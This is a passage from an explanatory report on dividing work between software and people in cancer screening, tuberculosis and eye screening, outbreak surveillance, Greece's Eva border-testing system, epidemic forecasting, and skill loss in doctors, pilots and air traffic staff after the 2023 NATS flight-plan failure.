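The UK's EDITH trial is much larger than MASAI but has only just begun. The BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported in 2025 that it would start that April. The NHS announced the first invitations on November 23, 2026, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*. Recruitment has started in Cambridge, the first of 30 planned sites.

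The trial's registration, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), sets out three arms for about 660,000 women. In the first, two humans will read each examination, as now. In the second, AI will replace the second reader. In the third, AI will sort examinations into those read by one human and those read by two, much as in MASAI. Each centre will use all three methods on different clinic days. The researchers will look for at least one extra cancer per 1,000 women and will accept no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. Results on interval cancers will take several more years.

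### Programmes that can do without a human reader

In 2021, the World Health Organization conditionally recommended letting tuberculosis programmes use software in place of human readers to interpret chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over, though it rated the evidence as low in certainty. The software scores each X-ray but doesn't diagnose tuberculosis. People who score above a threshold go on to a laboratory test, usually of sputum, and the rest normally don't.

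Many places where tuberculosis is common have few radiologists, so without software, patients may wait a long time for an X-ray reading or never get one. When Qin and colleagues (2021) tested five programs on X-rays of nearly 24,000 people in Dhaka, Bangladesh, all five outperformed the local radiologists. Each program could have halved the number of laboratory tests while still finding more than 90% of cases.

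WHO's minimum target for a test of this kind is 90% sensitivity and 70% specificity. If 200 of 10,000 people have tuberculosis, software that just meets the target finds 180 and misses 20. It also flags 2,940 healthy people, so the laboratory has to run 3,120 tests instead of 10,000. If the laboratory can run only 2,000, the screening programme must raise the threshold for flagging people and miss more of those who have tuberculosis.

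No single threshold works everywhere, because scars from earlier tuberculosis can look like active disease, and X-ray machines and patients differ between clinics. A programme can choose its threshold by giving a sample of local people both the X-ray and the laboratory test, then comparing the results at different thresholds. The sample needs to include people with low scores, because testing only those the software flags wouldn't show how many cases it misses.

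Scotland has used software for more than a decade to grade photographs of the retina, the back of the eye, in people with diabetes. The software looks for signs of retinopathy, damage that can lead to blindness. If it finds none and the picture is clear enough, no person needs to grade the photograph. Human graders see the rest. In a Scottish evaluation by Philip and colleagues (2007), the software detected 90.5% of patients with any retinopathy, compared with 86.5% for manual grading. Its specificity, the share of patients without retinopathy whom it correctly cleared, was only 67.4%, compared with 95.3%. A false alarm here only takes up some of a human grader's time, though this specificity would be poor if every flag sent a patient to hospital. A deferral system can therefore use a cautious threshold and leave people to remove the false alarms.

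In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration went further in 2018 by authorising IDx-DR, a program that gives primary care clinics a referral decision without an eye specialist interpreting the images. In its main trial, the program had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 91%.

### Why screening does better than the laboratory

These results look much better than those in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, where people working with AI usually did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. One possible reason is that screening divides the work by case. Radiologists no longer give every image equal attention, so their influence varies with the kind of case. Donahue and colleagues showed that this variation was necessary for synergy in their model. Programmes also learn outcomes later, through biopsies and cancer registries, and can use them to set thresholds.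 They do this centrally, so the division of work doesn't depend on how much each radiologist trusts the machine.

The contrast with the laboratory results is smaller when we use the same comparison for both. MASAI compared people using AI with people alone, so it demonstrated augmentation, which was also the usual laboratory result. It had no machine-only arm, so it can't directly establish synergy. PRAIM and EDITH have the same limitation.

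MASAI's data suggest that the radiologists contributed something the software lacked. Among the first 80,000 women, the AI group had 861 recalls and 244 cancers found. Recalling everyone with a score of 10 would have meant 2,875 recalls and caught 208 of those cancers. Recalling only the top 1% would have meant 490 recalls and caught 136. With 861 recalls, the software would therefore have caught at most 208 of the 244, so it would have needed to find at least 36 cancers that the radiologists had dismissed to match their total. It might have found some, but probably not that many.

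ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study of 55,581 women, comes closer to a direct test. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains that two radiologists read each examination without seeing the AI's result, and that the AI could send a case to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. Using the AI alone to flag cases would have found 246 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists. One radiologist plus the AI would have found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls. This looks like synergy, but radiologists at the meeting still decided whom to recall, even for the "AI alone" figure.

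The AI and a human reader may do well together partly because they miss different cancers. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, a study with 95 cancers, the AI missed eight, nearly all of them distinct masses. Fifteen were missed by at least one human first reader, and only seven of those were masses. These numbers are too small to establish a general pattern.

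The evidence for the other two reasons is thinner. Hernström and colleagues suggest that radiologists learned from the results of recalled women, because the gain in detection rose from 20% among the first 80,000 women to 29% in the full trial. The increase could also be due to chance. No trial has compared central thresholds with letting readers set their own, though PRAIM shows how readers can change the division of work when they have a choice. MASAI combined sorting with marks on the images, so its results can't separate their effects. EDITH should help, because one of its arms uses AI to sort cases and another uses it as a second reader.

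### When the threshold stops working

A threshold suits the equipment, software and people the programme tested it on. Transpara's makers had calibrated it to give each score from 1 to 10 to about a tenth of examinations, but only 7.2% of examinations in MASAI scored 10. This did no obvious harm because a person read every examination. Under full deferral, a similar shift could change the number of missed cancers without anyone noticing.

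*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes such a shift in Google's system. On 115,973 past mammograms from five NHS services, the AI had a sensitivity of 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and a slightly lower specificity. Both sensitivities were low because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared in that time. When they ran the system on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect anyone's care, the scores had shifted enough that the threshold needed recalibrating. A trial run like this is an inexpensive precaution for any programme.

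Software updates can have the same effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a Norwegian comparison, found that the version of Transpara used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening, and a newer version to 93.5%. In a programme that cleared every lower score, the update would halve the share of these cancers missed. Both versions gave the top score to only about 45% of interval cancers. An update that made the software worse at the same threshold would be as hard to notice from daily work as one that improved it.

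Some images are too poor for the software to score. An eye screening system that Google tested in Thai clinics rejected about a fifth of the photographs, often because the rooms were badly lit. Passing unreadable cases to a person is the safe choice, and MASAI did this for the 0.7% of examinations that the software failed to score. But a clinic with no specialist may have to send those patients elsewhere, so a programme needs to plan for these referrals before it cuts staff.

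Accuracy can also differ between groups. In Dhaka, all five tuberculosis programs did worse for people over 60 and people who had previously had the disease. MASAI did not record ethnicity. The study of Google's system found no systematic differences between demographic groups. EDITH will compare results by age, ethnicity, breast density and socioeconomic status.

Such differences are hard to detect in small groups. If a programme screens 2,000 women from a minority and 16 of them have cancer, finding 10 instead of 13 would lower sensitivity from 81% to 63%, but the drop could easily be due to chance. Programmes may need to pool data from several years or regions. Setting a lower threshold for a group whose cancers are missed more often could help, but it would also give members of that group more false alarms.

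### Auditing the cleared cases

If nobody looks at cleared cases, a programme discovers its misses only when people fall ill. To find out sooner, it can send a random sample of cleared cases to human readers. The estimated number of misses is

cancers found in the sample / (share of cases sampled × readers' sensitivity).

Suppose the machine clears 70,000 women and the programme audits 10% of them, using readers who detect 80% of cancers. If the readers find two cancers, the estimated number the machine missed is 2/(0.1 × 0.8) = 25. But because the estimate rests on only two cancers, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 90.

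Rare diseases therefore require large audits. In MASAI, radiologists had to read about 5,000 examinations with scores of 1 to 7 to find one cancer. An audit of 5,000 cleared cases that finds no cancer rules out only rates above about 0.6 per 1,000, three times the rate in that trial. A programme can learn more from the same number of readings by sampling more heavily just below the threshold, where misses are most likely. It then has to weight each cancer by the inverse of its chance of selection. If it audits half of the cases near the threshold and 2% of those with the lowest scores, each cancer found counts as two in the first group and 50 in the second. It should still sample the lowest scores, because the most worrying errors are cancers that the software scores as very low risk.

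The auditors shouldn't know that the machine has cleared a case, or they may look less carefully, as readers in PRAIM perhaps did. Programmes can mix audit cases into the ordinary queue and add some with known cancers to measure the readers' sensitivity. Tuberculosis may not be visible on an X-ray even at a second look, so some people below the threshold need the laboratory test.

Programmes can also detect problems without waiting for diagnoses by tracking the share of cases the machine clears. If it normally clears 60% and one site's figure rises to 70% after it installs a new scanner, staff should investigate and send more cases to people in the meantime. This check is quick, but it can miss a fault that gives low scores to the wrong people without changing the overall share. Matching cleared cases to a cancer registry would reveal such a fault, perhaps two years later, so the programme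 needs to keep the original images and scores and a record of the software version and threshold in use.

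## The machine detects outbreaks and officials choose the response

A cancer screening programme can eventually check a cancer registry to find out which patients it missed, but health agencies that watch for epidemics have no complete list of outbreaks to check against. They often have to act on early reports that may be false. Software helps them collect these reports, but analysts judge which ones matter and officials choose the response.

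### From a news story to a response

Many agencies use Epidemic Intelligence from Open Sources (EIOS), a WHO system that searches public sources for signs of health threats. WHO launched version 2.0 in October 2025, by which time more than 110 countries and around 30 organisations used the system, according to EMPHNET's *WHO upgrades its public health intelligence system to boost global health security*. Martín-Sánchez, Esquevin and colleagues (2026), in *Design and implementation of an evaluation framework*, describe how Germany's national public health institute, the Robert Koch Institute, worked with EIOS in 2023. A report passed through seven steps:

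1. Collection. EIOS gathers news stories, official notices and social media posts. WHO's *Collaboration* puts the current volume at hundreds of thousands of articles a day, from tens of thousands of sources.
2. Sorting. Software tags each article by place, disease and other topics, using keyword rules in several languages.
3. Filtering. Each team chooses what it wants to see. The German team chose 56 sources.
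4. Finding signals. Each weekday morning, a duty officer reads the articles and picks out events that meet set criteria, such as being unusual or likely to spread abroad.
5. Verification. The officer checks each signal against official sources.
6. Risk assessment. The officer judges how likely the event is to affect Germany and how badly. A daily meeting of the officers and their team leader decides whether to report it.
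7. Response. The reports go to government ministries, and the authorities decide whether to act.

Software does the first two steps and applies the filters that people set in the third, but it doesn't declare outbreaks. WHO is developing tools that would do more, including alerts for unusual patterns and summaries of groups of related articles in more than one language. Summaries save reading time, but an analyst who reads only the summary can't notice a detail that the software mistranslated or left out, such as whether a case is suspected or confirmed. Another planned tool will score articles for relevance so that analysts can filter out those with low scores. EIOS would then work like a screening programme that clears low-scoring X-rays, and someone would need to audit the articles it hides.

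The volume of articles rose tenfold early in the COVID-19 pandemic, so an emergency can overload analysts, just as the San Francisco power cut overloaded Waymo's remote staff.

### Time gained, false signals and missed events

For two weeks in July 2023, a German duty officer read articles from the usual 56 sources while an evaluator read articles from more than 1,000. The team reported 20 signals in that time.

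| | 56 sources | Over 1,000 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Articles to read | 1,138 | 35,546 |
| Reported signals that appeared in time | 15 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Articles per signal | 76 | about 2,200 |

Signals appeared in the wider search a median of half a day earlier than in the narrow one. If each article takes 30 seconds to skim, reading the results takes about an hour per working day for the narrow search and about 30 hours for the wide one. Weekend cover might save more time than extra sources. The median delay between a signal's appearance and the team's report was two days, but it fell to one day after Martín-Sánchez and colleagues excluded days when nobody was on duty.

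These figures probably understate missed events. The 20 signals were all ones the team had reported, so a threat that everybody overlooked would not count as a miss. The evaluation also found that 21 of the 56 sources were supplying no articles, although EIOS marked only five of them as inactive. An officer who sees no articles from a source can't easily tell whether nothing has happened or the source has failed.

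Other evaluations give mixed results. *Event-based surveillance in Republic of Korea* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that South Korea's disease control agency found 425 events in 99,945 articles between June and October 2023. The agency found eight of them an average of 20 days before WHO officially listed them. That lead is useful, but it applies to only 2% of the events, and official listings tend to be late because WHO has to verify an event first.

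*Global Variations in Event-Based Surveillance for Disease Outbreak Detection* tested EIOS and HealthMap, another system that monitors online reports, against reference data on flu outbreaks in 24 countries. Only 22 of 238 outbreaks triggered an alert within two weeks of their start. In eight countries, more than half of EIOS's alerts were false. The systems might do better with an unfamiliar disease, because newspapers may ignore seasonal flu until many people are ill. None of these three evaluations measured how well analysts would have done without the software, so they can't show synergy or even augmentation.

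### Eva at the Greek border

In the summer of 2020, Greece reopened to tourists but could test only about 17% of arriving households for COVID-19. From August to the end of October, a program named Eva chose whom to test at all 40 points of entry. It used reinforcement learning, meaning it adjusted its choices based on earlier test results. *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, describes how it worked.

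Each household filled in a form at least 24 hours before arrival, giving its members' ages, genders, and countries and regions of origin. Once a week, Eva sorted travellers into types, mostly by country, with separate types for groups that recent results had shown to be riskier. Each day it used the last 14 days of test results to estimate the share of each type that was infected.

Only about two travellers in 1,000 tested positive, so a single case could distort the estimate for a small country. If one of 20 travellers tests positive, the raw rate is 5%. Eva combined each type's results with an estimate for travellers in general. If the general estimate carries the same weight as 1,000 tests with two positives (an invented figure), the combined estimate is 3/1,020, or about 0.3%.

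Eva then had to balance finding cases with learning. If it had tested only the types that looked most dangerous, it would soon have had no recent data on the others and could have missed a sudden rise. It therefore gave each type a score λ that rewards uncertainty as well as risk. In simplified form, λ solves

λ = (1 − γ)m + γE[max(λ, p)],

where p is the type's unknown infection rate, m is the current estimate of it, E is the average over the values p might have, and γ is the weight on future benefits. The maximum appears because, after learning p, the program can keep testing a type that turns out to be risky and move on from one that doesn't.

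Suppose γ is 0.9 and one type is known to have a rate of 0.4%, so its score is also 0.4%. A second type is equally likely to have a rate of 0.1% or 0.6%. Its estimated rate is lower, at 0.35%, but its score is about 0.55%, so Eva would test it first.

Laboratories took up to two days to return results, so the scores would have stayed the same all day and Eva would have kept assigning tests to the same type. To prevent this, Eva reduced a type's uncertainty each time it assigned a test, as if the expected result had already arrived. About 40% of its tests went to travellers whom a program designed only to find cases that day would not have tested. Using these tests to gather information lowered the average estimated infection rate among those tested by about 20%.

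### What Greek officials still decided

No official reviewed Eva's choice of travellers, but border agents could also test people on their own initiative and did so for 0.6% of arrivals. Health officials set the number of tests available at each point of entry. A committee of experts let laboratories test samples in groups of five but rejected larger groups and rapid tests because it doubted their accuracy.

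Officials also decided which countries to "grey-list", which meant requiring travellers from those countries to show a negative test before arrival. Eva only suggested candidates, which the national COVID-19 taskforce discussed before the prime minister's office gave approval. Greece grey-listed ten countries that summer. In *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues explain that they chose methods whose reasoning officials without technical training could follow. They had to justify, for example, spending scarce tests on travellers who did not look especially risky.

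### How much Eva gained

In August and September, Eva found an estimated 1.85 times as many infected travellers as random testing would have found with the same number of tests. In October, when fewer people arrived and Greece could test a larger share of them, the ratio fell to 1.36. In the peak season, Eva also found 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as testing based on each country's published cases, deaths or share of positive tests would have found.

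Greece didn't run random testing alongside Eva, so Bastani and colleagues estimated its results by inverse propensity weighting. For each type of traveller, they multiplied the infections that Eva found by

(chance of a test under random testing) / (chance of a test under Eva).

Suppose 1,000 people arrive from each of two countries and there are 500 tests. Eva tests 400 people from the first country and finds eight infections, then tests 100 from the second and finds one. Random testing would test about 250 from each, so it would find about 8 × 250/400 + 1 × 250/100 = 7.5 infections, compared with Eva's nine. This estimate works because Eva picked people at random within each type, so those it tested represent those it didn't. It also depends on Eva having tested some people of every type.

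This is good evidence that Eva chose better than simple rules, but Bastani and colleagues left out the tests that border agents chose themselves, so we don't know whether the agents' judgment would have added anything. The figures also don't show how much Eva slowed the epidemic. Knowledge at Wharton reports that Greece went into a second lockdown in November after cases rose, though infections could also have spread within the country.

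Eva's estimates seem to have helped officials as well. Published case counts lagged behind infections among travellers by about nine days, and models using the published statistics were barely better than chance at identifying high-risk countries. Bastani and colleagues estimate that acting early on Eva's warnings kept out additional infected travellers, equal in number to 6.7% of those Eva caught.

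### People and models as forecasters

After detecting an outbreak, officials want to know how fast it will grow. Google Flu Trends, launched in 2008, estimated current flu levels from how often people searched for related terms. It underestimated the first wave of the 2009 pandemic, and in the winter of 2012–13 its estimates reached about twice the official figures. Google stopped publishing them in 2015. Health agencies now rely more on forecast hubs, which collect weekly predictions from many research teams and combine them into an "ensemble".

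Researchers usually grade these predictions with the weighted interval score, which is lower for better forecasts. For a range that should contain the true number 90% of the time, the penalty is the width of the range plus 20 times the distance by which the true number falls outside it. If 1,250 cases occur, a forecast of 800 to 1,200 scores 400 + 20 × 50 = 1,400, while a wider forecast of 600 to 1,400 scores 800. The full score averages these penalties over many ranges.

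*Comparing human and model-based forecasts of COVID-19 in Germany and Poland* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2022) collected forecasts from researchers and volunteers between October 2020 and March 2021. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* (Bosse, Abbott and colleagues, 2024) repeated the exercise in the summer of 2021. The table shows scores for forecasts two weeks ahead, divided by the hub ensemble's score, so a figure below 1 means the forecasts did better than the ensemble.

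| | Cases | Deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Germany and Poland: people | 0.89 | 1.26 |
| Germany and Poland: one epidemic model | 1.40 | 1.79 |
| Germany and Poland: ensemble with both added | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| UK: people | 1.03 | 0.89 |
| UK: people forecast the spread, a model calculates the rest | 1.20 | 2.10 |

In Germany and Poland, people forecast cases better than the ensemble did, but deaths worse, at every horizon from one to four weeks. People may have accounted for news that the models lacked, such as a coming lockdown, whereas deaths follow earlier cases after a delay that a model can calculate. Adding people and the epidemic model to the ensemble improved its case forecasts, but those forecasts were still no better than people's own, so the combination did not achieve synergy.

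This pattern did not hold in the UK. At four weeks, people's case forecasts were clearly worse than the ensemble's, with scores between 1.21 and 1.30. The method that had people forecast how many others each infected person would infect did especially badly on deaths, perhaps because participants couldn't see how many deaths their forecasts implied. The UK ensemble also included some human forecasts.

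Both studies were small. A typical forecast in the first combined the views of six people, and most participants in both dropped out after one attempt. The forecasters were also overconfident. In Germany and Poland, their 90% ranges for cases contained the actual number only 55% of the time two weeks ahead and 38% of the time four weeks ahead.

The ranking also depends on how one measures error. When Bosse and colleagues scored the UK forecasts by proportional error, people beat the ensemble on cases two weeks ahead, with a score of 0.96 to the ensemble's 1 (lower is better). Absolute error may matter more to a hospital planning beds at the peak, and proportional error to an agency watching for early growth.

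### Forecasts with language models

Language models have produced promising results, but only on past data. In *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025), an AI system wrote programs to forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States. Its forecasts were more accurate than the official hub ensemble's in most of the 52 jurisdictions.

*Integrating adaptive human behavior into epidemic models with large language models* (2026) uses the language model more narrowly, to estimate how much contact people will have in the coming week. An epidemic model then calculates the infections. Over 13 weekly forecasts of the autumn 2020 wave, each covering four weeks, this combination scored 1,298 on average. The same epidemic model scored 2,443 when contact was held at its current level, and three statistical methods scored between 3,047 and 4,148.

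The researchers gave the language model only information available at the time of each forecast. But the model's training data may include text about the lockdown that followed, which would give it an advantage it won't have in a new epidemic. To rule this out, researchers would have to submit forecasts to a hub before anyone knows the outcome.

### Why experience teaches so little

Eva received thousands of test results within two days of choosing whom to test. Officials who close schools get much poorer feedback, because they face few large outbreaks and each may involve a different disease. Bosse and colleagues cite earlier work in which people beat models at predicting two American flu seasons but did worse on chikungunya, a disease then new to the Americas. Even 21 weeks of forecasts for Germany and Poland covered only a few turning points, and every method missed the November peak in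 Germany.

The response also changes the outcome. If officials act on a warning and the outbreak fades, they may have prevented a disaster or reacted to a false alarm. Accounting for the response can also make forecasts more accurate. In *EpiWorld* (2026), adding information about government measures to an existing epidemic model cut its error in predicting the US Omicron peak by about a third.

A forecast that already assumes a government response can mislead officials who use it to decide whether to respond. Suppose forecasters predict only 2,000 hospital admissions because they expect a lockdown. If the government takes the low number as a reason not to impose one, admissions will be much higher. The government needs a projection of what would happen without a lockdown, but if it then imposes one, nobody can check that projection against events.

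### What accuracy cannot settle

Even with perfect projections, a government would still have to decide what to do. *On a Reinforcement Learning Methodology for Epidemic Control, with application to COVID-19* (2025) tests software that chooses restrictions for ten days at a time. The software's designers fix the weight on intensive care at 1 and try weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 on social and economic cost. The software can find a good policy for each weight, but it can't determine which weight is right.

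Suppose strict measures cause 200 units of medical harm and 900 of social and economic harm, while mild measures cause 600 and 100. If social and economic harm is given a weight of k relative to medical harm, the total is 200 + 900k for strict measures and 600 + 100k for mild ones. Strict measures cause less total harm when k is below 0.5. Two governments that accept the same projections could therefore reasonably make opposite choices. A single weight also does not show who is harmed, and the people who lose work or freedom may not be the ones the measures protect.

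This may be why governments have kept such decisions for themselves. *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management*, a review of research on these methods, found no lockdown or travel restriction that relied on them alone. In Greece, grey-listing a country reduced non-essential travel from it by about 39%, a heavy loss for an economy that depends on tourism. Bastani and colleagues could in theory have calculated the best infection rate at which to grey-list a country, but they struggled to get officials to state how they valued infections against lost travel. Instead, an estimated rate above 0.5% typically started a discussion in which officials weighed other factors. Officials could then consider facts that Eva lacked, but without a record of their reasons, nobody could later tell whether an exception served public health, tourism or diplomacy.

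## Keeping skills and a manual fallback

Greek officials kept making the grey-listing decisions themselves, so they stayed in practice. Many other arrangements leave people only the cases that software can't handle, and those people get less practice as the software improves, a problem Bainbridge warned of in 1983. Suppose a controller resolves 1,000 conflicts a year, 20 of them difficult. If software takes over 950 of the easy ones, the controller gets 95% less practice, and 20 of the remaining 50 conflicts are difficult, which raises the share of difficult cases from 2% to 40%.

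People can lose manual skill, such as holding an aircraft steady, or judgement, such as working out which of two instruments is wrong. An agency can also lose staff, because it has little reason to keep paying people to do what its software does. Training can restore skill and judgement, but it doesn't help if too few people are on duty.

### Endoscopists after routine use of AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Late in 2021, four Polish centres introduced AI software that marks possible growths on the screen, and used it on some days but not others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared examinations done without AI in the three months before and after its introduction. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000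 colonoscopies. The share of examinations without AI in which they found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4% (95% confidence interval for the drop, 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points).

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 examinations before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was withdrawn. The researchers counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the rates in the two countries aren't directly comparable.

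| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no significant change between the first and last phases in either group. But their result for experienced doctors doesn't rule out a fall from 28% to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

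The Polish study has several confounders, most of which Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They did 795 of the relevant examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so doctors may have been more hurried in the second. The patients in the second period were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they had no data on how long doctors spent searching.

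The middle column of the table gives another reason for doubt. The Polish doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had without it a few months earlier, although in randomised trials such software typically raises detection by about eight percentage points. The drop could be due to chance. If it is real, either the patients or the pace of work had changed, or the doctors had become less careful even when using AI.

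Three months is also a short time for doctors averaging nearly 28 years' experience to lose a skill. They may have searched less carefully on days without AI because they had come to rely on it. A refresher course would do little about that. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost clinical skill only in the Polish study, and calls that evidence an early signal.

AI may even help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later performed better, but the study included only six endoscopists.

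### What pilots forget

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. With the autopilot off, the pilots mostly stayed on course and at the right height, even though few regularly practised flying without any automatic guidance.

The pilots did worse when they had to track their position using radio beacons instead of the flight computer. Seven misjudged the point at which to break off the approach, and six failed to fly the correct heading afterwards. Only one completed the exercise without a significant error.

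The researchers also made instruments fail and disabled the warnings. When the altimeter lagged, all 16 pilots noticed that something was wrong, but the five who didn't check the other altimeters strayed from their assigned height. When every airspeed reading was false, 15 pilots set off the stall warning, eight of them at least four times. In 2009, the crew of Air France flight 447 had to take over after faulty airspeed readings, and the aircraft stalled and crashed into the Atlantic. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* quotes the accident report, which listed a lack of training in manual flying at high altitude among the causes.

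Casner and colleagues had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so they couldn't measure how much skill their pilots had lost. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors, which fits the idea that pilots keep their judgement by following what the automation is doing. But weaker pilots may simply find it harder to concentrate.

Manual skill fades too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach and found that long-haul pilots flew it less accurately than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total experience. Long-haul crews make only a few flights a month, so the result reflects too little practice, and automation is only one cause of that. Gillen (2010) asked 30 airline pilots to fly five basic manoeuvres on instruments alone, and their performance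 on all five was below the standard for an airline licence. The pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, so an airline can't find out whether its pilots need practice by asking them.

None of these studies tested air traffic controllers or metro control-room staff, so we don't know whether the pilots' results apply to them. The results are still a reason for concern, because both jobs depend mostly on judgement.

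### The UK flight-planning failure

Staff numbers were the main limit on 28 August 2023, when the software that processes flight plans for NATS, the UK air traffic control provider, shut down. The CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which an independent panel wrote for the UK's aviation regulator, traces the fault to one flight from Los Angeles to Paris:

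1. The airline filed a valid plan. Eurocontrol converted it to a European format and added extra waypoints, the named points that define a route.
2. The UK software looked for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan.
3. It then tried DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
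4. The flight now appeared to leave UK airspace long before entering it. The software treated this as a critical error and disconnected itself, so that it wouldn't send false data to controllers.
5. The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same.

All this took about 20 seconds. The backup had its own power supply, data feed and equipment room to protect against broken equipment, but it ran the same software on the same type of hardware, so it gave no protection against a programming error. NATS had required the software to handle duplicate waypoint names, but the manufacturer missed part of the logic when writing the code. The system had processed more than 15 million plans before this combination of circumstances occurred.

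Staff could still type in flight plans by hand. They had seven terminals at the Swanwick control centre, enough to correct the few plans the software normally rejected. Staff at the other centre, Prestwick, had no training in entering full plans.

More than 700,000 passengers and others were affected, often for several days. Aviation News Online's *UK CAA publishes 2023 NATS failure interim report* says that about 300,000 people had flights cancelled, 95,000 had delays of over three hours and 300,000 had shorter delays. The review puts the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million. It found no reports of safety incidents resulting directly from the failure.

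### How fast a backlog grows

In a busy hour, the software typically processed 800 plans, while staff could process about 60. If a plans arrive each hour and staff can process m, the backlog after t hours is

(a − m)t.

With these rates it grows by 740 plans an hour and reaches 2,960 after four hours. Repairing the software doesn't remove the backlog, because new plans keep arriving. If the repaired system can process c plans an hour, clearing the backlog takes

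(a − m)t / (c − a)

hours. A system that could process 1,000 an hour (an invented figure) would need almost 15 hours after a four-hour failure.

NATS avoided such a queue by cutting traffic. The controllers' system held processed plans for the next four hours, but these went out of date as flights changed speed or route. Staff had to use their limited capacity to correct the data for aircraft already in the air. NATS limited traffic to 360 flights an hour at 11:00, 60 at 12:20 and 30 at 13:00. Much of the backlog therefore consisted of passengers waiting at airports, and rebooked journeys continued until the following weekend.

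### Practice and drills

Yuichi Mori, who worked on both endoscopy studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling. Regular work without automation might help, and the results for long-haul pilots support this. But the Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI in the second period, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If the drop reflects lost skill, that much unaided work wasn't enough to prevent it.

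Practising without the software can also be worse for patients. Less experienced doctors in Norway found polyps in about eight more patients per 100 when they had AI. Where time allows, people can instead judge each case before seeing the machine's answer, as radiologists did with higher-scoring X-rays in the Swedish screening trial. This gives them practice while keeping the software's help.

Airlines can let pilots fly manually in good conditions, but some pilots are reluctant. Halldale's *Global Survey Reveals Manual Flight Skills Crisis* (2025) describes a survey of about two dozen airlines in which respondents said pilots feared that small deviations would show up in flight-data monitoring. Many airlines discourage or forbid manual practice on passenger flights. The European regulator, EASA, encourages airlines to emphasise manual flying but wants them to assess carefully when pilots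 may practise it on commercial flights. An airline that wants its pilots to practise should at least avoid penalising them for small, harmless deviations.

Simulators let staff practise handling failures that are too dangerous to create in service. But in the 747 experiment, the seven pilots who had at least sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's training did no better than the others. Casner and colleagues suggest that such training may cover only a few familiar failures. A drill should therefore vary the fault and give no warning of it, and instructors should record both whether staff notice a problem and whether they find its cause.

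A yearly drill may be too infrequent. *Evidence for recency of practice standards for regulated health practitioners in Australia* reports that skills in emergency airway management and defibrillation decline four to six months after training, and skills in keyhole surgery after six to eight months. The benefits of simulator practice can last for months. *Surgery and technical skill decay* describes an experiment in which 15 novices received either surgical simulator training or none. Five months later, the trained novices still showed improved skills when operating on live pigs. Other services could use these intervals as a starting point, but would have to test their own staff to find the right one.

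Organisations need drills, just as individuals do. During the UK failure, an engineer took an hour and a half to reach the site for a restart that nobody could do remotely. NATS didn't ask the manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure began, and the manufacturer estimates that it then found a solution within 30 minutes. A rule to call the manufacturer after, say, one hour would have taken almost no money or effort. A realistic rehearsal might have revealed the need for such a rule, and would probably have shown that the telephone conference system couldn't handle so many airlines and airports. The CAA review recommends regular rehearsals across the industry. A report on a major failure in December 2014 had already criticised the lack of joint planning.

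### Staff, reduced service and different software

NATS estimated that entering flight plans manually at 80% of the software's capacity, or 640 an hour, would require about 200 extra staff to provide round-the-clock cover for the busiest seven months, at a cost of £10.75 million a year. At the pace of the existing seven terminals, it would also require about 75 terminals. The backlog would then grow by 160 plans an hour instead of 740.

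Those staff would pay for themselves if they prevented the whole cost of a failure like the one in 2023 every seven to nine years. The previous major failure was almost nine years earlier, so the cost is not obviously excessive. But some disruption would remain at 80% capacity, and NATS warned that so much typing would introduce errors and create an unacceptable safety risk. The review accepted that manual entry on this scale wasn't justified, and asked NATS to look for smaller improvements.

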